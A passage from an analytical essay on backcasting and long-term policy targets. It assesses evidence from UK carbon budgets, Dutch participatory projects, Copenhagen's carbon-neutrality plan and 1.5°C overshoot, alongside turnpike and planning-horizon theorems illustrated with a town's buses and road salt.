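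It is also unclear how much the budgets contributed to Britain's policy. Denmark and Germany were building wind farms long before the UK passed its Act. The budgets probably made it harder for later governments to drop the policy, because a minister who abandons it has to explain in public how the country will meet a legal limit. This benefit can't be confirmed, because we can't observe what Britain would have done without the Act.

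The country can also meet a carbon budget and still be behind on the way to net zero. It is allowed to emit 1,950 million tonnes in the fourth budget period, and it emitted 1,124 million in the first three years. That leaves 413 million a year for 2026 and 2027, and emissions in 2025, counted in the same way, were already 11% below that. But the government set the fourth and fifth budgets when the target for 2050 was still an 80% cut. Parliament later raised the target to net zero and left these budgets unchanged, so the Climate Change Committee says the country has to do better than both require.

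The committee therefore focuses more on Britain's pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 to 2030. To keep it, the country would have to cut emissions almost twice as fast as it does now. Credible plans cover 44% of the necessary cuts, and plans with some risks cover another 15%. No plan exists for 17% of the cuts. The committee's main advice is to switch cars, heating and industry to electricity sooner, above all by taking policy charges off electricity bills so that heat pumps become cheaper to run than boilers.

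This part of the system works well as a test of present decisions. The committee can tell ministers in 2026 that a target for 2030 is at risk of being missed, and name the sectors responsible. But it can only advise, and the government's latest plan cuts emissions from buildings and road transport more slowly than the previous one.

### A target without a pathway

Project Independence shows what can happen when a government announces a target without working out how to reach it. President Nixon launched the project in 1973, within a month of the oil embargo, to end American oil imports by 1980. Craig and colleagues, one of whom was working in Washington at the time, say the published graph was a sketch to support a policy goal, with little or no analysis behind it. Some energy experts predicted almost at once that the plan would fail, and in 1980 imports were higher than in 1973.

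A simple backcast would have shown that replacing imported oil within seven years required companies to find and develop large new fields, which often takes much longer, or drivers to replace most of their cars with smaller ones. Neither seems possible in that time, even with an immediate start, so the most useful result of working backwards would have been a later target date.

Britain had 42 years between its Act and its target, and electricity companies could replace coal plants with equipment they could already buy. The British target was therefore also much easier to start on, so the comparison doesn't prove that five-year budgets made the difference. But the budgets did require the government to say what it would do in the first five years.

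### Choices settled and choices put off

Each of these plans gave firm advice about some decisions and left others for later. Lovins wanted Americans to insulate buildings, make cars more efficient and stop ordering large power stations. He thought they could leave the exact energy mix of 2025 open until the twenty-first century. A town that had to build sooner could choose equipment that would work with several energy sources. For example, it could heat homes from neighbourhood hot-water tanks, warmed by coal at first and by solar collectors or wind-driven heat pumps later.

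The advice on efficiency has held up best, because it made sense with any source of energy. The advice to leave the energy mix open was also sound, since nobody expected cheap solar panels or abundant gas. His preference for coal as a bridge fuel looks worst.

Lovins also insisted that the country had to choose, because the hard and soft paths were "mutually exclusive". Each would take the money, skills and political support that the other needed. He says events have confirmed this, because the two compete for customers and influence. But they can compete without excluding each other. Nuclear power and renewables each supplied about 9% of American energy in 2025, and Sweden has built a lot of both. A planner who accepts a claim like Lovins's will reject options that could have stayed open.

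Robinson was confident about efficiency, but the studies he consulted gave different estimates of how much switching to renewable sources could reduce Canada's emissions by 2005, and he left that amount uncertain. He expected that efficiency alone would probably not be enough, but starting with it would at least allow more time for other measures.

In Britain, the firmest decisions concern things that people are about to build or buy. New buildings in England and Wales will need low-carbon heating under rules that take effect in 2027, with a year's transition. Carmakers have to sell a rising share of electric cars, and nearly one in four new cars was electric in 2025. A new fossil-fuel heating system or car would still be burning fuel many years later, and low-carbon replacements for both are already on sale.

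The government has put off much of the rest. The Climate Change Committee finds no clear plan for most industrial heat. It also finds no details yet of how the government will help poorer households now that it has closed the scheme that supported about a third of recent heat pump installations in existing homes. The largest gamble is on engineered removals, meaning equipment that takes carbon dioxide out of the air or captures it from burning plant material. The government expects them to provide 17% of the cuts between 2031 and 2037, but hasn't explained how the industry will grow that fast.

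Some of this delay is reasonable, because officials may learn which factories can run on electricity, and a mistake there would be expensive. Removals are different, because the industry has to exist before it can expand. As with the boiler installers, a government that waits without building capacity uses up its slack, even though the budget for those years still balances on paper.

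## The record in cities, regions and local projects

The effects of a local project are easier to trace than the causes of a fall in a country's emissions, because an evaluator can ask many of the participants what they did afterwards. Few evaluators have waited long enough to do this. Dutch organisers ran several dozen participatory backcasts from the early 1990s onwards, but when Quist began writing his thesis in 2003, no study had set out to measure what any of them had led to after five years or more.

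### Three Dutch projects, years later

Quist chose three projects, all about food and farming. In the meat project, participants imagined a future in which plant-based and other non-animal protein foods had replaced a substantial share of meat. In the land-use project, they planned how farming around Winterswijk, in the eastern Netherlands, could share land with nature, recreation and water supply. The household project was about how families could shop, cook and eat more sustainably.

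He interviewed participants, read documents and looked for three kinds of evidence. One was new activity, with the people and money behind it. Another was whether anyone still used the vision to decide what to do. He also checked whether organisations had changed their rules or habits, and whether others had resisted. This table sets out what he found; the last row adds up his estimates for the separate activities:

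| | Meat | Land use | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–1997 | 1993–1997 | 1998–2000 |
| Budget | €2 million | €2 million | €200,000 |
| Visions worked out | One | One | Three |
| People who championed the vision | Two | Two | None |
| Protection by senior managers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main aim | Follow-up | Follow-up | Academic results |
| Money for later activities | Roughly €7–12 million | Roughly €8–17 million | Under €200,000, mostly staff time |

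After the meat project, researchers ran a €1.5 million programme on protein foods, and companies spent another €5 million to €10 million on developing and selling products. The dairy company Campina brought a meat alternative to market, but Quist counts this as an outside factor, along with growing sales of vegetarian food and interest from foreign food companies. Some of the money would probably have gone into meat alternatives without the backcast. The agriculture ministry later ended its active support, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important.

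The land-use project had more effect on government. The province, the water board and the water company all changed some of their practices, and planners wrote the project's principles into regional plans for parts of the Winterswijk area. Other regions copied the approach and drew up their own visions. Quist is again cautious about crediting the project for these changes, because most of these organisations were involved in several similar activities at the time.

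Participants in the household project wrote proposals for further work, but funders rejected them. The small groups that had formed around the proposals then broke up, and the three visions "faded away".

Even the two successful projects stayed small. Quist describes the results as niches, meaning protected or specialised activities that might later grow. All three projects started from the idea that the environmental burden of meeting people's needs should fall by a factor of 20, or 95%. No reduction on this scale had happened by 2006, although the organisers had never expected one within ten years.

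### Why two of them led somewhere

Quist links follow-up to several features that the meat and land-use projects shared. Participants developed one vision instead of comparing several. Individuals promoted the vision after the workshops, and senior managers in the ministries and partner organisations protected the work. Partners contributed money or a lot of staff time, which gave them a reason to use the results.

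The method doesn't explain why the three projects had different results. Quist identified the same five steps in all of them, from studying the problem to planning the follow-up. The organisers of the household project carried out all five, yet the project led to almost nothing afterwards.

He also found that a vision had to be both stable and flexible. In the meat project, groups kept the central idea, that much better non-animal proteins would matter in a sustainable diet, and adjusted the rest to suit their own work. The town council could do the same with its tram. A hospital and a shopkeeper might have different pictures of 2050 and still both support the plan, the hospital because staff could get to work without parking, and the shopkeeper because customers could get to the shop without parking.

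These findings are plausible, but three cases can't show which features mattered, if any, because every feature on Quist's list was present in both successes and absent from the failure. The meat and land-use projects also came from the same government programme. And having a champion may be partly a result of success, because people are more willing to attach their name to a project that already has money and powerful supporters.

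Budget size is another possible explanation. If follow-up had been proportional to the original budget, the household project would have led to roughly €0.7 million to €1.7 million of later activity. It led to less than €0.2 million, so something else was probably involved. But a project may also need to reach a certain size before a ministry or company notices it. Quist also found that most of the later activities in the other two cases would hardly have happened without government funding.

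The household project had also had only about six years to show results by the time Quist finished, compared with about nine for the others. All three cases come from one field in one country, where the government was unusually willing to pay for this kind of work. Quist had worked on the meat and household projects himself, so he knew one success and one failure in detail, but an outsider might have judged both differently. The things on his list are sensible for an organiser to arrange, but the list is much weaker as evidence that arranging them will work.

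### What participants learn and what governments do

In all three projects, some participants came to see the problem or its solution differently. An evaluator who had questioned them a month after the last workshop would therefore have found learning in the household project too, and might have called it a success. Quist found that follow-up was more closely connected with joint learning, in which groups of participants came to agree on what the problem was or how to approach it, than with such individual changes of view. Joint learning occurred only in the meat and land-use projects.

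His evidence on influence is less favourable to participation. Participants had a large say in the household visions, the project with the least follow-up. In the other two projects, small groups of selected participants had considerable influence at certain stages, but the organisers controlled the process throughout. The organisers of the AI workshop in Washington hoped that people would feel more ownership of scenarios they wrote themselves. They may be right, but the next stage would still need funding.

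Inviting only people who control budgets might well produce more follow-up, but toward a target that suits them. The town could get its tram quickly if the council, the bus company and the largest employer agreed on the route, but that route could still miss the estates where the fewest people own cars.

Whether participation worked also depends on its purpose. *Participative backcasting* (Carlsson-Kanyama, Dreborg and colleagues, 2008) describes workshops held in five European cities to involve local stakeholders in planning for sustainability. An organiser with that aim can see by the end of a workshop whether people came, spoke and produced a future they could support. Someone has to check a city's budgets years later to learn whether it then built or paid for anything different.

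According to *Foresight in Hindsight* (van Holsteijn, 2019), most evaluations of scenario work take place during the exercise or shortly afterwards. They give fairly good evidence for early benefits, such as better discussion and more thought about the future. Evidence about effects on policy is scarce, although many published studies cite such effects as a reason for using scenarios.

She therefore followed up two exercises in the Dutch province of Limburg more than ten years after they took place, using 21 interviews and policy documents from the time. One was a backcast for Parkstad, a former coal-mining region. Its 2003 report, *Op Hete Kolen* ("On Hot Coals"), described a desired future for the region in 2030, with five principles and action points in seven areas. The organisers had chosen "frontrunners", people expected to lead change, as participants.

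Officials used the vision in housing, tourism and culture, and not much elsewhere. Some interviewees thought it had been very influential in their own field and others thought it had had no influence, but they agreed that it hadn't set the direction of the region as a whole. Policy documents stopped referring to the report within about six years, when its target date was still two decades away. Interviewees blamed abstract action points, conflicting political interests and a lack of investment. New politicians and officials who didn't remember the vision had also arrived.

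The other exercise was a set of four exploratory scenarios that the province wrote in 2006. The report was supposed to help with three policy documents, but only one of them mentioned it. Its main benefit was that a small group of people began to think further ahead and had better-organised discussions. Interviewees told van Holsteijn that the quality of the research hardly mattered to this benefit. If so, a council can't judge a backcast by asking participants whether it was useful, because they might say yes even if it included a tram that could never be built in time.

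Van Holsteijn concludes that backcasting may suit regional policy better than exploratory scenarios because it connects a vision to particular measures. Her reasoning makes sense, and housing officials in Parkstad did take up some of those measures. But she compared only one backcast with one set of scenarios, and the backcast failed to guide the whole region, which was its main purpose.

*Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning* (van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues, 2023) compares ten cases in Africa, Europe and North America in which people used backcasting or similar methods to prepare for the effects of climate change. It assesses each case on four dimensions: inputs and setting, process and methods, results, and impact. Separating results from impact is useful because a finished vision of a safe coast in 2050 counts as a result even if nobody acts on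 it.

Van der Voorn and colleagues advise backcasters to do more to help people use the results in practice and in decisions, which suggests that governments don't routinely do so. They also recommend better computer models of the system, ways to switch between pathways, steps that work in several futures, and more participation by marginal groups. These are mostly proposals for improving the method, and they don't establish how much backcasting has changed what governments build.

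Impact is also harder to measure for adaptation than for emissions, because no single number shows whether a region has become safer. Van der Voorn (2023), in *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management*, gives the example of a sea wall that protects a coast for some years. Families move in behind it because the area seems safe, so more people are in danger if the sea breaks through. An evaluator who assessed the wall soon after construction would record a success, because this added risk would not yet have developed.

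### An 80% cut in Dutch transport

Other backcasts have a figure and a date, so anyone can check the outcome. The Dutch study by Geurs and van Wee was part of an OECD project on transport that wouldn't damage health or ecosystems. Its targets for 2030 were to cut transport emissions of carbon dioxide by 80% from their 1990 level, and those of nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and fine particles by 90%. It also had targets for noise and land.

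The project took its targets from international guidelines on health and the environment, and deliberately left out economic and social goals. Researchers looked at economic and social consequences only after they had described a transport system that met the targets. This kept them from weakening the targets at the start to make them affordable, but it also meant that a minister who asked what the country could afford had to wait until the last step for an answer.

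Geurs and van Wee concluded that better technology wouldn't be enough. The Netherlands would also need strict changes in how people travel, and economies would have to change internationally. They assumed that other rich countries would make the same cuts, an assumption that matters a great deal for a small country with one of the world's busiest ports.

Their clearest advice was about timing. They estimated that it takes at least 15 to 30 years to replace all the road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft in use. To complete the replacement by 2030, manufacturers would have had to stop selling the old types between 2000 and 2015, and engineers would have had to develop the new ones before that. Railways and new housing areas also need long preparation. Measures therefore had to start soon, which they thought would probably require a radical change in the usual Dutch policy cycle.

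An 80% cut over the forty years from 1990 required emissions to fall by about 4% a year. Instead, carbon dioxide from Dutch transport rose by about 30% during the 1990s, so by 2000 the required rate was about 6% a year. The country also missed the government's official target for road traffic, which was no growth in emissions between 1986 and 2000.

Most cars on Dutch roads still burn petrol or diesel, and with four years left, the 80% target is out of reach. The backcast had given a usable answer in good time, at least for cars, but neither it nor the government's own, much easier target led the government to act on that answer.

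### Copenhagen's last fifth

Copenhagen went further and made its target official policy, announcing in 2009 that it would be carbon neutral by 2025. The short version of the city's *Copenhagen Climate Plan* set out a vision of becoming the world's first carbon-neutral capital, with a milestone of cutting emissions by 20% between 2005 and 2015. The council adopted a fuller plan in August 2012. *Ambitious Copenhagen*, from Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the intended cut at around 1.16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

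Copenhagen's climate plan has the main parts of a backcast, whether or not its planners called it one. Its targets covered energy use, energy production, transport and the city's own operations, and City of Copenhagen's *CPH Climate Plan Roadmap 2017-2020* describes all of them as critical to becoming carbon neutral. The city carried out the plan in three periods, each with its own roadmap, so that politicians could adjust the measures as they went. City of Copenhagen's *KBH 2025 Klimaplanen Roadmap 3* covers the last period, from 2021 to 2025.

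In its accounts for 2023, the City of Copenhagen reported that its emissions were 77.9% below their 2010 level, and it expected the reduction to reach about 80% in 2025. Most of the reduction came from power and heating plants that stopped using fossil fuels. Single-year figures need some care, however, because part of the 14.1% fall between 2022 and 2023 came from new and more precise data on the city's trees rather than from an actual change in emissions.

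For the last fifth, the city was relying on equipment to capture carbon dioxide from the chimney of its waste incinerator for storage underground, according to the University of Copenhagen (2022). In August 2022 the semi-public company that runs the incinerator gave up its application for state funding. The mayor, Sophie Hæstorp Andersen, then said that the 2025 goal was no longer realistic, according to CPH Post's *Copenhagen abandons 2025 CO2-neutrality goal* (2022).

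The loss of the capture plant made the mayor give up the date, but it wasn't the only failure. *Copenhagen CO2 neutrality in 2025* (Hansen, 2022) cites an internal status report from 2020 that already forecast a shortfall of at least 33%. Setbacks in the wind and solar programme later added about 38,000 tonnes to the emissions that the City of Copenhagen expected to have left in 2025.

The incinerator is a case of lock-in. It opened in 2017, only eight years before the target date, so carbon neutrality by 2025 required its owners either to fit carbon capture equipment or to remove as much carbon dioxide elsewhere as the plant emitted.

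The 20% milestone for 2015 could not have exposed this problem, because a city can cut emissions by a fifth just by changing the fuel in its power stations. Copenhagen needed another milestone for the hardest part of the pathway, such as a funded and approved capture plant by 2020. If the city had missed that milestone, the council would have had five years to look for another way, instead of a little over three.

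How much the target contributed to the 80% is also uncertain. In the City of Copenhagen's *Klimastrategi 2035* (2025), its leaders credit ambitious goals with bringing inspiration and large results, and point out that every Danish municipality has since set its own climate target. But part of the fall in 2023 came from lower-emission electricity and heat and from drivers buying electric cars. National policy and the market affect both, so a city with a more modest target would also have benefited.

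The result also depends on how the city counts wood. Many of its plants switched to biomass, and the international rules that Copenhagen follows do not count the carbon dioxide from burning it in the city's total, on the reasoning that new trees will absorb it again. A green party, the Alternative, objected that burning biomass at two of the city's plants released more than 1.7 million tonnes in 2023. That is more than the total cut the 2012 plan aimed for. Hansen calls the switch controversial, and the city now wants to use less biomass, so it will have to replace some of the equipment that helped it reach 80%.

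The council adopted the new strategy in September 2025. By 2035 the city wants to absorb more carbon dioxide within its borders than it emits. It also wants to halve the emissions caused by what residents consume, from about 10 tonnes a person to 5, and to halve those from the city's own purchases. The strategy's figures include all energy produced in the city, whoever uses it, so they can't be compared directly with the old plan's.

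The hardest part is still carbon capture. Copenhagen's first status report on its 2035 climate strategy, *Orientering om status på Klimastrategi 2035* (2026), states that the city can meet its goal for emissions within its borders only if someone builds a carbon capture plant there before 2035. This time the dependence is at least explicit, and the report lists carbon capture among the areas where the city has to act.

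The city is further from having a pathway to its consumption goal. Decisions already made elsewhere should bring consumption emissions down from 10 tonnes a person to just under 8, leaving the city, its residents and its companies to cut almost 3 more. The first action plan, for 2026 to 2028, contains no measures on food, consumer products or travel. Politicians had removed those chapters from the draft, and the liberal party Venstre welcomed this because it thought most of the measures went too far into people's private lives. The city acknowledges in the strategy that it doesn't yet know all the tools it will need.

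Other cities are taking a similar risk. Das (2026), in *European cities plan to offset a fifth of emissions through carbon removal*, reports on an analysis of 103 European cities that aim to be climate neutral by 2030. They plan to offset about a fifth of their emissions through carbon removal, much of it by trees and land, but few have a clear strategy for it. With four years left, a city counting on a capture plant should already be able to name its site, owner and funding source, and a city counting on trees should already have planted them, because saplings absorb very little carbon in their first few years.

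## When every option, or none, leads to the target

A city with four years left can reject most of its options, because few of them would work in time. A council with twenty-four years left often can't reject any. Suppose the town wants no diesel buses on its streets in 2050, and in 2026 it has to decide what to do about forty old ones. A bus lasts 15 years, so even a diesel bus that the council buys this year will be scrap by 2041, and an electric one can replace it. With some made-up but plausible figures, the options look like this:

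| What the council does in 2026 | Cost to 2041, € million | Exhaust CO2 to 2041, tonnes | Diesel buses in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys diesel buses | 30 | 45,000 | None |
| Buys electric buses | 33 | None | None |
| Runs the old buses until 2030, then buys electric | 31 | 12,000 | None |

Every option passes the test in the last column, so the council needs a second criterion to choose between them. It should buy diesel buses if it wants the lowest cost, or electric ones if it wants to cut emissions quickly. If it mainly wants to avoid the risk of batteries failing in cold weather, it may prefer to wait and see how electric buses perform in other towns.

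Here the choice depends entirely on the second criterion. If the mayor announces that the town bought electric buses because of its 2050 target, she is giving the wrong reason, since the diesel buses would have met the target too. The council chose electric buses for cleaner air between now and 2041, and residents who object to the extra €3 million should argue about whether the cleaner air is worth it.

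The council could try ranking the options by slack, because the test also covers how easily it can still reach the target. If it buys diesel buses, it can put off the switch until about 2047 and still have three years to rewire the depot and replace the fleet. Extra slack would be valuable if the council had only six months of it, but 21 years is longer than any likely delay, so it is hard to see why the council should pay €3 million for more.

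### When the endpoint doesn't matter yet

Economists found a more general version of this in growth theory. In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow asked how a country should build up its capital if it wants a particular mix of factories, machines and stocks at the end of a long plan. They concluded that it should first move to the mix that grows fastest, stay close to it for most of the plan, and turn towards the mix it wants only near the end. They compared this to a long drive, on which "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike" (an American toll road), even if that adds a few miles at either end (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, 2025).

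Results of this kind are now called turnpike theorems. In a 1976 review, Lionel McKenzie described a version in which an economy that starts near the turnpike stays close to it for most of the plan, whatever capital the planner wants at the end. Jinkichi Tsukui worked out such a path for Japan from data on what its industries bought from each other, and the Japanese government used the resulting model in its planning.

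*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) gives an example, taken from earlier work, in which a planner decides how hard to fish a habitat that can hold at most 5 units of fish. She wants the best total return over the period. With the example's prices and costs, the best stock to hold steady is 2.75 units. If the habitat starts with only 0.5 units, she should not fish until the stock reaches 2.75, and then fish at exactly the rate that keeps it there. Just before the end, she should fish as hard as she can, because the calculation gives no value to leftover fish.

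If one unit of time in the model is ten years, the stock takes 4.8 years to recover and the final burst of fishing lasts 2.3 years. Both times stay the same however long the plan is, so in a fifty-year plan the stock spends about 43 years at 2.75. Adding a target for the final year changes only the end of the plan:

| Stock required in year 50 | What the planner does at the end | When she starts |
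|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Fishes as hard as possible | 2.3 years before the end |
| 1 unit | Fishes as hard as possible | 6.4 years before the end |
| 2.75 units | Nothing new | Never |
| 4 units | Stops fishing | 2.4 years before the end |

Four villages with these four targets should all fish in the same way for the first 43 years, so the choice of target doesn't affect what any of them should do now. The cost of fishing matters much sooner. If it rose by half, the best steady stock would be 3 units instead of 2.75, and every village would have to change its plans for most of the fifty years.

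Trélat and Zuazua prove an exact version for problems in which the system responds linearly to the planner's actions, and costs rise with the square of the distance from preferred levels. Write x(t) for the state at time t on the best path, x̄ for the best steady state, x₀ for the start, x₁ for the endpoint and T for the length of the plan. Then there are positive constants C and ν, the same for every start, endpoint and length, such that in any long enough plan

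|x(t) − x̄| ≤ C × (|x₀ − x̄| + |x₁ − x̄|) × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)))

The left side is the distance from the turnpike. On the right, the first exponential is large only near the start, and the second only near the end. If ν is 0.2 per year, the second is 0.37 five years before the end and 0.0003 forty years before.

The theorem requires that the planner can steer the system from any state to any other. Irreversible choices break this condition. A fishery that has lost all its fish can't get back to 2.75 units. If residents want a street of old houses still standing in 2050, that target matters to this year's decision about demolition, however distant it is. The best long-run course can also depend on the starting point. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) covers problems where different starts lead to different steady states, and notes that sometimes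 no steady state attracts all the best paths.

The rules and costs also have to stay the same throughout the plan. When batteries get cheaper every year, the best steady state keeps changing, and a planner who settles at today's will soon be at the wrong one. A limit on a running total is also a problem because, as in the French car study, early emissions still count at the end.

### How far ahead to look

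A related result in operations research concerns how much of the future a planner needs to know. In 1958 Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin studied a firm that knows its future demand, pays a fixed charge for each order and pays to store whatever it doesn't use at once. Suppose the firm's best plan for the first t years includes an order in year t. They proved that however many years the firm then adds to the plan, it can still order in year t and plan the years before t separately. By this planning-horizon theorem, nothing that happens after year t gives the firm a reason to change its earlier orders.

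Take the town's road salt. Each delivery costs €1,000, storing a tonne for a year costs €10, and the town will need 40, 50, 30 and 150 tonnes over the next four years. Storing 150 tonnes for even one year would cost €1,500, so it is cheaper to order that salt in year 4. The council then has to compare only the ways of covering the first three years:

| Deliveries in | Delivery charges, € | Storage, € | Total, € |
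|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,300 |
| Years 1 and 3 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Years 1, 2 and 3 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The council should order 120 tonnes now. A perfect forecast of the winters from year 5 onwards wouldn't change this, so the council has no reason to pay for one.

The council does need to know about year 4. If that winter is mild and the town needs only 20 tonnes, the council has to look further ahead. In a five-year plan, the best first order is then 90 tonnes if the town needs 30 tonnes in year 5, but 120 tonnes if it needs 50.

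The theorem also assumes that the price of salt stays the same and that the supplier can deliver any amount. If the supplier can send only 100 tonnes a year, the council has to stock up on salt before year 4, and a harsh year 6 may force it to start even earlier. A limit on capacity lets distant needs affect present decisions, as it did with the boiler installers.

In the Wagner and Whitin problem, the shed is empty each time the council orders, so earlier orders no longer matter. Building a tram line or demolishing a street, however, limits later choices for generations. Both kinds of theorem are therefore most useful for decisions that people can repeat or reverse, such as buying salt or setting this year's catch. People usually backcast when they face decisions they can't repeat or reverse, and in those cases they can't dismiss a target just because it is distant.

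### No way left to stay below 1.5°C

The test also fails to rank options when no available action can still reach the target. The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit is now such a target, at least if warming must stay below it throughout.

Besides the 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of 1.5°C, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, give budgets for looser limits. The years in this table assume that emissions stay at the 2025 level of 42 billion tonnes:

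| Limit | Budget for an even chance, billion tonnes | Years left | Budget for an 83% chance, billion tonnes | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 | 3 | 30 | Less than 1 |
| 1.6°C | 320 | 8 | 170 | 4 |
| 1.7°C | 500 | 12 | 300 | 7 |
| 1.8°C | 680 | 16 | 430 | 10 |
| 2°C | 1,050 | 25 | 690 | 16 |

These chances cover only the uncertainty about how strongly the Earth responds to carbon dioxide. The budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how much people cut methane and other pollutants. When Forster and colleagues include further uncertainties, the budget for a high chance of meeting the lowest limits becomes negative, meaning past emissions have already used it up. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the budget at 150 billion tonnes, but this hardly matters given uncertainties of this size.

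The feasible set can be empty in practice even when the remaining carbon budget is above zero. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would have to reach zero in about six years, by early 2032, to stay within 130 billion. This is physically possible, but nobody who studies the subject thinks people could do it. According to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), no pathway that scientists have assessed now holds warming at 1.5°C without first exceeding it. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also concluded that a breach was unavoidable, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports.

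So the set is empty because of a judgement about what people can build and will accept. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's report, explains that its scenarios limit the near-term growth of wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon storage to what current trends and planned projects support. That judgement looks safe, because the Global Carbon Project expects total carbon dioxide emissions to rise slightly in 2026, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Someone who thinks a wartime-style mobilisation is possible could still reject the limits.

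When every option fails, a pass-or-fail test rates a wind farm and a coal power station the same. A minister could reason that the target is lost whatever she builds and choose on cost alone, like the council that bought diesel buses, but with much worse results. The harm from warming keeps growing beyond 1.5°C. According to the summary of UNEP's report in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), every further five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

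### Repairing the target

To rank the options again, planners have to change the target or the question they ask about it. They can keep the target and set a later date, which works well when only the final state matters. If the town cuts car trips to a quarter by 2055 instead of 2050, residents put up with five more years of traffic and then have what they wanted.

Setting a later date is a poor way to fix a target that limits a running total. If the world's carbon dioxide emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year at the start of 2026 to zero at the start of 2050, they would total about 500 billion tonnes, which is the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C. Moving the end date to 2060 would add another 210 billion tonnes, and the new total would exceed the budget for 1.8°C.

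Planners can also accept a higher limit. A target of 1.7°C would again distinguish the wind farm from the coal station, since a world that keeps building coal stations will miss it. But IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, warns that the world could use up the 1.7°C budget within about 12 years, and governments might then relax the limit again. Accepting a higher limit also means giving up on returning to 1.5°C, which some low-lying island states may need in order to survive.

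UNEP's new benchmark is the lowest temporary overshoot it considers possible, with a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* quotes an earlier UNEP report that called this kind of path the best one left, but "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway".

Governments can rank present plans against this target because it comes with milestones. Global greenhouse gas emissions have to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030, by 45% by 2035 and by 69% by 2040. Countries' new pledges would cut them by 11–15% by 2035 even if every government kept its word. The pledges together fall short of the 2035 milestone, but a government can still see which of its options would bring it closer to its share of the cut. Meeting that milestone requires cuts of about 5.7% a year, starting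 in 2025. If emissions in 2026 are no lower than in 2025, the required rate rises to about 6.4%.

Returning to 1.5°C depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* estimates that reversing each 0.1°C of warming would require removing about five years' worth of current emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal technologies now take out less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in half an hour. New forests absorb much more, but only about half as much as permanent deforestation releases.

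Even if people manage the removal, they won't get the old climate back. Forster and colleagues note that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cancels the warming from emitting one fairly well after a small overshoot, but less well after a large one. The Tyndall Centre's *Limiting Overshoot*, which discusses the UNEP report quoted by Eos, adds that some losses will be irreversible even if temperatures return below 1.5°C. A planner who describes the target only as "1.5°C in 2100" leaves out the ice sheets and forests that may disappear on the way.

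Overshoot can also turn an empty feasible set into one too large to be useful, because planners can allow more emissions by assuming more removal, as with the IEA's pathway. If they assume 500 billion tonnes of removal instead of 320, the world can emit another 180 billion tonnes first, more than four years' worth.

Changing the benchmark can also make failure look like progress. UNEP measures an emissions gap for 2035, the difference between the emissions countries have pledged and the emissions the benchmark allows. The gap is 16 billion tonnes against the new benchmark, but would have been 25 billion against the one in UNEP's previous report. Rogelj points out that the gap shrank because the new benchmark allows more emissions, not because countries did better.

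Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticises the earlier UNEP report for barely mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out. Apathy is a fair worry with any target due in 2100, because no present minister will be in office then. The milestones for 2030 and 2035 partly address this worry, as long as governments don't replace those too when they miss them.

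Planners can also compare options by how far each misses the target. The wind farm then ranks above the coal station because it leads to less warming, and nobody has to agree on a new limit first. For the climate, this seems the best of the repairs, since each additional fraction of a degree adds to the harm.

Comparing options that all miss the target still requires a choice about how to measure the miss. Suppose warming rises above 1.5°C and comes back down in straight lines. On one path it peaks at 1.7°C and stays above the limit for 60 years, and on another it peaks at 1.9°C but stays above for only 30. The average excess multiplied by the number of years is 6 degree-years on both paths. A reef that dies at 1.8°C survives only on the first path, while a farmer whose crops fail whenever warming is above 1.5°C would prefer the second. UNEP wants to keep both the size and the length of the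 overshoot small, which is sensible but doesn't settle this choice.

Measuring how far an option falls short makes little sense when the target is a real threshold. A traveller who misses the last bus by a minute is no better off than one who misses it by an hour, and a flood wall that is slightly too low may save nobody in the flood it was meant for. If a planner can't reach such a target, she should spend the money on something else, such as moving people out of the flood's way. Where a near miss has value, a smaller miss is always better, so the government still has to decide how much it will pay to avoid each tenth of a degree of warming.

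## When nobody knows how a present choice affects the target

A minister who can no longer keep warming below 1.5°C still knows that a coal station leads to more warming than a wind farm. By contrast, the town council can't say whether its proposed car park at the edge of town would make it more or less likely to meet its target for car trips in 2050. The target is clear, but the car park might lead drivers to take the bus or families to keep an extra car.

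It is easy to confuse this problem with a long chain of steps that will probably fail somewhere.

### Poor odds and a clear ranking

Suppose the tram depends on ten steps, including getting a grant, a permit and the strip of land, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all ten succeed is about 11%, the same as for the ten assumptions in a detailed image of the future. It would be about 33% with five steps and 1% with twenty.

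The condition "if the earlier ones have gone right" matters a lot. If one supportive transport minister would settle all ten steps, the chance for the whole chain could be close to 80%. The town may also have other routes to the target. If it has three separate routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 29%.

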